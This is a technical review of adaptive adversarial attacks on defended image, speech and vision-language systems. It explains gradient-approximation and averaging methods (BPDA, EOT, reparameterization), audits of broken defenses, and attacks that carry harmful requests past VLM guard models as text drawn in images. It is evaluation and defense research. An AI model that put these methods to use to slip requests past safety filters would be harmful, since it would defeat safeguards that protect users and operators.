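# Adaptive attacks on multimodal defenses with non-differentiable components

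## Defended multimodal systems and what an adaptive test measures

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense under test. The concept comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning system make a mistake. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Models that accept images or speech alongside text face this problem and a cruder one, since a request that a safety filter would catch in typed form can get through as words drawn in a picture.

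Developers often respond by adding a component before or after the model and leaving the model unchanged. Many of these components are non-differentiable, meaning they give no usable gradient (explained below) from output back to input. The standard attacks depend on that gradient, so they can fail even when there are inputs that would defeat the system.

### The chain of components

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A neural network called an image encoder converts the image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the typed text to generate an answer. In a pipeline voice assistant, a speech recognizer converts sound to text, a language model generates a reply, and a synthesizer converts the reply to sound. Defenses add more steps to these systems.

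| Component | Place in the chain | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier | Before the model | A cleaned image: the purifier adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) |
| Random transformation | Before the model | One or more randomly altered copies of the input |
| Captioner | Between the image and the language model | A text description in place of the image |
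| OCR filter | On the image, before the model | A decision to allow or block, based on text that optical character recognition finds in the image |
| Speech recognizer | At the front of a voice assistant | A transcript |
| Guard model | Before the model, after it, or both | A decision to allow or block |

The speech recognizer is there because the product needs it, but for an attacker it has much the same effect as a captioner.

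Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, built a defense that combines several of these links. The VLM first transcribes any text in the picture, then follows a second instruction to restate the request in plain words. A guard model classifies the restatement, and if the guard lets it through, the VLM answers the original input. An attacker therefore has to get the restatement past the guard and also get the VLM to comply with the original input. The transcription step addresses a weakness of text-only guards, which blocked none of the harmful requests that arrived as images because the text channel held only a harmless placeholder.

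### Gradients, perturbations and the budget

A classifier's loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that grows as the output for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that increases the loss. This change is called the adversarial perturbation.

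Evaluations limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a different photograph. This limit is called the perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). Under the most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ bound, no pixel may change by more than ε. A usual value is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256. Real attackers need not respect this limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the rule is a highly limited model of real threats. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails even under this rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

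The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget and runs for a hundred steps or many more.

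Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from networks with usable gradients, so it does not apply to a system that passes data through a captioner or a yes/no filter.

### How a component stops or spoils the gradient

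Software computes a gradient by working backward through the chain of steps and multiplying their derivatives. If one step's derivative is zero, the gradient is also zero for that step's input and everything before it.

Rounding has a derivative of zero except where its output jumps, and at those points the derivative does not exist. For example, a preprocessor that rounds 0.42 to 0.4 also rounds 0.43 to 0.4, so that small change in the input has no effect on the output. A guard that returns only "allow" or "block" behaves the same way because its output changes only at a threshold. Conversion to text does too. A speech recognizer picks the most probable words, so a slight change in the sound usually leaves the transcript identical until, at some point, a different word replaces the old one.

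Random components make gradients less reliable. If the system crops or blurs each image at random, one backward pass gives the gradient for only one crop, and a step that helps against that crop may do nothing against the next. Long computations can make the gradient vanish or explode through repeated multiplication alone. A purifier that runs its denoising network many times in sequence behaves like an extremely deep network. If each of a hundred steps shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, less than 0.00003 of it remains. If each step instead enlarges it by a tenth, it grows to almost 14,000 times its original size.

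*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defense makes missing, wrong, random, vanishing or exploding, so that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. Standard repairs include replacing the step that blocks gradients with a differentiable substitute (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA) and averaging over many random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT). Testers can also search by trial and error without gradients, but how well that works depends on what the system lets them observe.

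### What the attacker may know

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs, but gets back numbers such as the probabilities of possible answers, and can keep changes that move those numbers in the right direction. An attacker with output-only access receives just the final text or label, and so can't tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

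Knowing how a defense works is separate from having access to its weights. Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a system works (Kerckhoffs' principle), and Carlini and colleagues apply this assumption even to black-box tests. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse, so the choice of access level affects what a result can support.

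### Static tests, adaptive tests and the two scores

A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs made before the defense existed or without regard to it. Static tests are popular because they are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether a defense stops existing attacks. They show little about an attacker who adapts to the defense. Athalye and Carlini (2018) wrote in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that security against an attacker unaware of the defense "is not useful". Later tests of language-model defenses strongly support this view. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve such defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, while the original papers had mainly reported success rates near zero.

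An evaluation described as adaptive can still miss successful attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined thirteen published defenses, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it for the new one. Another was optimizing a loss that did not track attack success, so even reaching its best possible value did not guarantee a working attack.

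Evaluations of classifiers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. The two need not add up to 100%. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack on those 90 makes it misclassify 45, robust accuracy is 45% and the ASR is 50%.

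For systems that generate text, an ASR depends heavily on how the tester counts successes. If a request succeeds on 1% of tries, an attacker who may try 392 times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques, in which one attack had 392 sampled answers per request and its rival had one. Both results were called ASR. Neither way of counting is wrong, but the first measures the chance of at least one success in 392 answers and the second measures the chance of success in a single answer.

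Trying different attacks matters as much as repeating one. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 100 harmful requests to a VLM behind its best single guard. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, and the strongest succeeded 36% of the time, but at least one attack worked on 66 of the 100 requests. That last figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can choose a method for each request. The sample is small, so each of these figures is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, but the gap between 36% and 66% is much larger than that.

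Someone also has to decide what counts as success, and for generated text the judge is usually another model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because its mistakes fall differently, one system scores 60% and the other 46%. This matters particularly for defenses that garble an input, since they may change how the answers read as well as how harmful they are.

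### One input has to pass everything

An attack on a defended system succeeds only if a single input gets past every component and the attacker's result still comes out at the end. For a system with a guard on each side of the model, the condition for an input $x$ is

$$S(x) = G_{\text{in}}(x)\cdot G_{\text{out}}(F(x))\cdot J(F(x)) = 1$$

$F(x)$ is the answer after all purifying, captioning or transcribing. Each $G$ is 1 if its guard allows the content and 0 if it blocks it. $J$ is 1 if the answer actually gives the attacker what they wanted and 0 otherwise. The attempt fails if $J$ or any $G$ is 0.

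Beating each component separately does not show that the full system can be beaten. For example, a tester might try ten inputs that make the same forbidden request against a system with one input guard. Inputs 1 to 5 are so vague that the guard allows them, but the model gives a harmless reply to each. Inputs 6 to 10 state the request clearly, and the guard blocks them all, though the model complies with all five when the guard is removed. The attack success rate is therefore 50% against the guard alone and 50% against the model alone. Against the full system it is zero, not the 25% that multiplying the two rates would give.

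If a share $p$ of a set of inputs passes the guard and a share $q$ of the same set defeats the model, the share that does both is only guaranteed to be at least $p + q - 1$. If both rates are 90%, at least 80% of the inputs do both, but if both are 50%, it is possible that none do. This bound doesn't hold when the two rates come from different sets of inputs.

A second reason to test the whole chain is that some components change what the next one receives. A perturbation tuned against a bare classifier may no longer work after a purifier alters it.

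Zhang and colleagues ran into this kind of conflict when they tried splitting a request across the text and image channels so that no view the guard checked would look harmful. The splits that evaded the guard were also weak against the unguarded model. A better search might still succeed, since the same input can look harmless to a guard and be useful to an attacker. A tester can look for such an input by giving the attack a combined objective, as in the robustness tests of *VLMShield* (2026), a detector for malicious VLM prompts.

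An end-to-end attack is one that the tester optimizes and scores against the complete system. However, Tramèr and colleagues often found that only one or two parts of a complicated defense mattered, and that targeting those alone gave simpler and stronger attacks. Testers can use this shortcut to find candidate attacks, provided that the final score comes from the full system.

### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

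One working attack refutes a claim that a defense withstands all attacks of a given kind. To prove the claim, a defender would have to show that no such attack works, and a test can only try some of them. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry between attacking defenses and constructing them. Every attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a defense keeps 60% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its robust accuracy is at most 10%, and the 60% figure was an overestimate from a weaker attack.

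To refute a robustness claim, an attack must stay within the limits for which the defender claimed robustness. An image perturbed by more than the stated ε does not refute the claim, though it may be useful to know about. If the claim is a percentage, the attack must lower accuracy over the whole test set below that figure, so a few broken inputs are not enough. Some claims have held up under such attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks for a network trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% when they attacked it independently.

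Failed attacks are evidence of robustness only after the tester has ruled out a faulty attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks. The attack should work on the same system with the defenses removed. Doubling the number of steps should not raise its success rate; if it does, the attack stopped too early. With no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack should always succeed, since it could replace the image entirely. A non-differentiable component can make an attack fail this last check, which shows that the attack is faulty. Even if the attack passes every check, a better one that nobody has tried might succeed. Random testing is weaker evidence still. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

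A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the asymmetry. Such proofs exist for some classifiers, but they cover only specific test inputs and a specific perturbation budget. According to a review of defenses in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the leading method can typically certify robustness only to perturbations smaller than those people fail to notice.

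## Nine image defenses of 2018: approximating gradients and averaging over randomness

The term "obfuscated gradients" comes from Athalye and colleagues' audit of defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They examined the nine whose designers argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof, leaving out two with provable guarantees and one meant to resist only black-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

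### Accuracy under attack

The white-box attacker also had a full description of the defense. For randomized defenses, this included the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn for a given input. Athalye and colleagues used the dataset and perturbation budget that each defense's designers had chosen. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, any wrong label counted as a success. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs with many similar classes, so an error such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little. The attack on ImageNet therefore had to produce a specific wrong label, picked at random, for each of 1,000 images.

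| Defense | What it does | Images and budget | Designers' own result | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% (alone) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags inputs at unusual distances from their neighbors | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Their adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
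| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | Over 60% | 0% (alone) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a border at random | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward one that a generative model rates as more probable | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% (alone) |
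| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one a generator can produce | MNIST, 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | An unlimited attack fooled the strongest version under 5% of the time | 55% (idea behind it: 0%) |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on PGD examples | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

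Unlabeled budgets are $\ell_\infty$ limits on the change to any one pixel. The two budgets marked $\ell_2$ are limits on the root-mean-square change over all pixels.

In three rows of the table, "alone" means without adversarial training. The designers of thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend also proposed combining their defenses with it, and Athalye and colleagues give results for two of these combinations. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but their attack reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves by itself. PixelDefend did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained network. LID's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had never intended it as a defense, only as a way to study adversarial examples.

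The study's table gives a budget of 0.005 for the input transformations, but the text gives 0.05. The study also reports 5% accuracy for LID at a budget of 0.031, while an appendix reports 2% at about half that budget, even though a larger budget should never leave accuracy higher. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusions about those defenses.

Both defenses whose claims survived are forms of adversarial training. It chooses the network's weights θ to do well on the worst perturbation that an attack can find:

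$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. This design does not interfere with the gradient, and the designers had already run strong attacks, so the audit had little left to find. Surviving is still a modest achievement, because a network with 47% accuracy misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. The cascade version did much worse, keeping 15% accuracy where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% at the same small perturbation budget. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and does not protect against kinds of perturbation absent from training.

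### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use "gradient masking" for any case in which a model has no useful gradients, and "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design makes this unavoidable. They sort the seven cases by cause. Shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, occur in thermometer encoding, LID and several of the input transformations. Stochastic gradients, which are random, occur in activation pruning and random resizing. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which both run a long computation on every input. A defense can belong to more than one group. For example, image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs, is both non-differentiable and random.

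### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Many preprocessing defenses have the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ cleans the image and $f$ classifies it. Let $f$ here also include the loss, so that its output is a single number. By the chain rule, the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} = J_g(\hat{x})^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

where $J_g$ is the table of derivatives of each output pixel of $g$ with respect to each input pixel. If $g$ rounds, $J_g$ is all zeros and the product is zero, however informative the classifier's own gradient is.

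A cleaning step has to leave the picture recognizable, though, so its designer builds it such that $g(x)\approx x$. The function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its table of derivatives. Putting that in place of $J_g$ gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}$$

The tester cleans the image with the real $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the uncleaned image. This is the identity case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

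Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 4/7, or about 0.571, because 0.52 × 7 = 3.64, which rounds to 4. Suppose also that the loss rises as this pixel gets darker, with a derivative of −2 at the classifier's input. The derivative of rounding is 0 here, so the true gradient for the original pixel is −2 × 0 = 0, and PGD doesn't change it. If the attack replaces rounding with the identity when it computes the gradient, the derivative is 1, the gradient is −2 × 1 = −2, and PGD steps downward. A step of 0.015 takes the pixel to 0.505, which still rounds to 4/7. The next takes it to 0.49, and since 0.49 × 7 = 3.43, the pixel now rounds to 3/7, or about 0.429. The attack has moved the original pixel by 0.03, within a limit of 0.031, and changed the classifier's input by 0.143, nearly five times as much.

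Only some pixels are close enough to a border for this to work. But if pixel values are evenly spread and the attacker darkens all of them by 0.03, about 21% of them (0.03 ÷ 0.143) cross a border, and each of those drops by 0.143. The average drop across all pixels is 0.03, the same as without rounding. The identity therefore approximates the average effect of rounding on thousands of pixels well, even though it is inaccurate for a single pixel.

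The stand-in belongs only on the backward pass. If the tester also used it on the forward pass, the attack would in effect run against a classifier with no defense. After the first step in the example, the tester would compute the loss at 0.505 and record progress, while the real classifier was still receiving 0.571. Every later gradient would come from an image the real classifier never processes. Athalye and colleagues tried the substitution on both passes and found it completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

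In the general case, the non-differentiable step can be anywhere in the network and need not resemble the identity. The tester finds a differentiable function close to it, runs the real step on the forward pass and differentiates the substitute on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding needs this version because it turns each pixel value into a string of digits. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, where the $k$-th digit is 1 if the pixel exceeds $k/10$. The substitute for each digit is a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/10,\,0),\,1)$, which starts to rise at the threshold where the real digit jumps. The designers' own gradient attack on the encoding left accuracy at 50%. BPDA reduced it to 1% at half the perturbation budget and to 0% at the full budget.

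BPDA also works against defenses whose computations are too long to differentiate through. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed end-to-end attacks because differentiating through every step of the purifier took too much computation and the gradients vanished. Replacing the purifier with the identity on the backward pass avoids both problems, and the attack reduced accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues had to use a newer version of PixelDefend's generative model, because a trained copy was available, so they tested a close relative of the original defense. Identity BPDA works poorly against purifiers built from diffusion models.

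Because each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Breaking LID did not require BPDA. LID depends on an input's nearest neighbors, and the gradient toward the current neighbors is a poor guide to which neighbors would be best, so the designers' adaptive attack failed. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

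### EOT: averaging over the random draws

When a defense picks a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$ for each input, no fixed function is left to attack. What the attacker can raise is the average loss over the draws, and this average has an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[f(t(x))] = \nabla_x \sum_t p(t)\,f(t(x)) = \sum_t p(t)\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

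The middle step holds when the probabilities $p(t)$ do not depend on $x$, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by drawing $k$ transformations, computing a gradient for each and taking the mean. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Suppose a defense chooses between two crops with equal probability, and the gradient for some pixel is +3 under one crop and −1 under the other. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel up half the time and down half the time, and makes no progress on average. An attacker who averages the gradients over both crops gets +1 and moves the pixel up at every step.

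The evaluation of random resizing and padding shows that averaging over too few random patterns can make a defense look stronger than it is. The defense rescales a 299-pixel image to between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at random inside a 331-pixel frame, which makes 12,528 possible patterns. The designers' strongest attack optimized one perturbation over a small, fixed set of patterns and left accuracy at 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbation had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT draws fresh patterns at each step, so it doesn't need to go through all of them. It produced the chosen wrong label on every image and cut accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

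That stricter count is useful for any randomized defense, since one lucky draw could otherwise count as a successful attack. For stochastic activation pruning, averaging ten draws per step gave usable gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or to just under 10% on the ten-out-of-ten count. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this defense, because the pruning probabilities depend on the neurons' activity and therefore on the input. The averaged gradient leaves out that dependence but still worked well enough for the attack. The number of draws EOT needs varies by defense.

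The two methods combine easily. Against the input transformations, Athalye and colleagues used EOT alone for random cropping, BPDA alone for JPEG compression and for reducing the number of color levels, and both together for quilting and for a method that drops pixels at random and fills them back in. EOT needs only the distribution of the random draws, although the designers had credited the defenses' robustness partly to the attacker not knowing the draws themselves.

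### Reparameterization: searching where the purifier changes nothing

Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. Given an input $x$, the defense searches by gradient descent, from several random starts, for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and classifies that image instead of $x$. An attacker could in principle differentiate through the whole search, but the gradients explode or vanish.

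Reparameterization avoids the loop by a change of variable. The attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable $h$ whose outputs the purifier $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. Then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, and the attacker can optimize over $z$ without differentiating $g$ at all. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself serves as $h$, because the closest generated image to a generated image is that image. The attack minimizes

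$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original digit. The second is small when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between them. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded on every image, with a perturbation less than 1.5 times the size needed to fool an undefended classifier.

That result is the 0% in the table, and it applies to a version of Defense-GAN with a perfect search. The real search doesn't reach the best match, so it returns an image slightly different from the attacker's, and the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues then used identity BPDA against the real system, which lowered accuracy only to 55%. The remaining accuracy came from the flaw in Defense-GAN's search. A tester who evaluated only the idealized version would have reported a complete break.

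### Five warning signs

Several of the failures were visible in the designers' own results. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest a defense is spoiling gradients.

| What the tester sees | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should only help, so a worse result means the longer attack got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can |
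| An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the picture with one of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | A working gradient should beat blind guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
| A larger budget does not bring more successes | Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one |

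The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding showed a sign of gradient masking, because its designers measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% under examples transferred from a different network. Defense-GAN showed another sign by resisting most attacks of unlimited size. The clearest example of this second sign is an ensemble built on error-correcting codes, which Tramèr and colleagues later studied. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than 10% on ten equally common classes. The designers took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

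Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of obfuscated gradients, so finding none of them is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Thirteen defenses that came with adaptive evaluations

By 2020 the advice had spread, and designers routinely reported adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses from leading conferences, though the case notes list no explicit adaptive evaluation for three of them (the Fourier, Max-Mahalanobis and EMPIR defenses). All but one of the design teams replied and agreed that the attacks worked. The table uses CIFAR-10 images and a budget of about 0.031 unless otherwise noted.

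| Defense | Originally reported | Under the new attack | What the first evaluation lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 0.16% | Attacks that look beyond the local gradient |
| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected | An objective aimed at the detector's statistics |
| Generative classifier | Standard attacks mostly failed | Attack always succeeds | Focus on the one score that decides the label |
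| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST) | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Changing about 15 pixels is enough | A gradient taken through the preprocessor |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% | A loss that fits the way the network picks a label |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% | Numerically stable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | 48% accuracy | 0% | Enough steps; the designers ran ten |
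| EMPIR, a mixed-precision ensemble | 13.5% accuracy at 0.1 | 1.5% | An explicit adaptive attack; the designers ran standard gradient attacks |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Most adaptive attacks failed | Attack always succeeds | Probably a correct implementation |
| Mixup inference | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% | Averaging the gradient at every step |
| ME-Net | 35% accuracy; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% | Averaging over the random masks |
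| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% accuracy | 11% and 37% | A loss that tracks success |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time in one setting | 0% accuracy, none detected | A simple objective in place of four combined terms |

Two of these defenses contain non-differentiable steps much like those in the 2018 defenses. One, k-winners-take-all, was designed to make gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This breaks the loss into many tiny plateaus. Changing the input by 0.1% can move it to another plateau, and the gradient on one gives no information about the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which recovers the slope at a larger scale. The defense is not random, so the averaging smooths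 the loss rather than removing randomness added by the defense. With adversarial training added, the network did far worse than adversarial training alone would have done, because its designers had trained it on attacks that hardly worked.

ME-Net drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image by matrix estimation. Its designers attacked it using BPDA, with the identity function approximating the preprocessing, and restarted the attack several times, but each step followed the gradient from a single random mask. Averaging over 40 masks per step cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the preprocessed image looked like the masked image, not the original, so the identity was a poor approximation of masking and reconstruction together. It approximated reconstruction alone much better, but an attack that used it only there and differentiated through the mask was no more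 effective. They also attacked the classifier without the preprocessor and couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. So the designers were right that training on damaged images made the classifier more robust, though only slightly.

The stage at which an attack averages over randomness also matters. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen other images before classifying it. Its designers ran many separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, but each of those attacks had already failed. Averaging the gradients inside one attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the network had without the defense.

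Even correct averaging can serve the wrong goal. The Odds are Odd flags an input if adding noise changes the classifier's scores more than it would for a normal image. The designers attacked it with PGD and EOT, and it caught most of the results, because PGD pushes the classifier to abnormally high confidence and the detector picks that up. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for a perturbed image $x'$ whose scores $z(x')$ match those of an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class, by minimizing

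$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught at most 17% of the results. With EOT applied to this objective, the detector caught none. The original evaluation had shown no obvious warning sign.

The speech defense transcribes the first part of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript, since adversarial audio tends to lose its effect when cut. The designers' own attack, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, still failed some of the time. Tramèr and colleagues wrote nearly the same attack, optimized it for three cutting points at once, and always succeeded. The typical perturbation grew only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536. They suspected a bug in the designers' attack but could not confirm it, because the designers had not released the code.

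Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the techniques was too weak, not that the techniques are worthless. For the asymmetrical defense, doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point, so they consider their figures close to the true values.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges that with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier adaptive ones. On 24 defenses it matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard automatic test, and for ten of the models it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples. But beating AutoAttack is weak evidence that adaptive attacks can be automated, because AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely by hand. The tool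 is a better first test, but attacking a defense built on a new idea may still require a part that nobody has written yet.

### Transformations designed to resist BPDA

Some designers looked for transformations that violate the assumptions of the 2018 attacks. Tramèr and colleagues object that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and is still not robust. They call this an informal no-free-lunch theorem. Resisting the 2018 versions of BPDA and EOT is therefore only the first step in an evaluation.

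Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, say that a resistant transformation should preserve the classifier's answers, move the image far from the original, give a different output each time, and be non-differentiable. The distance is meant to defeat the identity stand-in, and the non-differentiability to defeat EOT, which needs a gradient for each draw. Each of their two defenses chains a compression step to a random distortion. They report targeted attack success below 7% after 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT combined.

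The argument is incomplete because a large distance from the original rules out only the identity as a stand-in. General BPDA accepts any differentiable approximation, and a random distortion such as resizing or shifting has a natural one. EOT was also usable against non-differentiable defenses in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues combined it with BPDA against quilting. One of the two defenses reuses the random resizing layer that they had already broken. The 7% is also a rate for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. A defender should want to see the untargeted rate, which is easier for the attacker to raise.

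Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, went further and made the transformation itself an adversarial attack. Before classifying an image, their system perturbs it to fool a second, simpler network, and the main classifier is trained to classify images perturbed this way. The perturbation can change each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the attacker's budget, and takes 13 steps from a random start. Each step contains a sign function and a projection, and the errors from approximating these with smooth functions accumulate over the steps. In Xiao and Zheng's tests, BPDA worked when the transformation had one or two steps and almost never when it had more than four. Reparameterization would need a function that produces the second network's adversarial examples directly, and the network they trained to do this fitted its training images but failed on new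 ones.

The choice of second network greatly affected robustness. With an untrained one, the average transformed image stayed close to the original, and identity BPDA cut accuracy to 30.6%. With an adversarially trained one, accuracy under the same attack was 80.5%. The defense's lowest accuracy under any attack tried on CIFAR-10 was 78.1%, compared with 42.7% for ordinary adversarial training and 82.9% for the defense on clean images.

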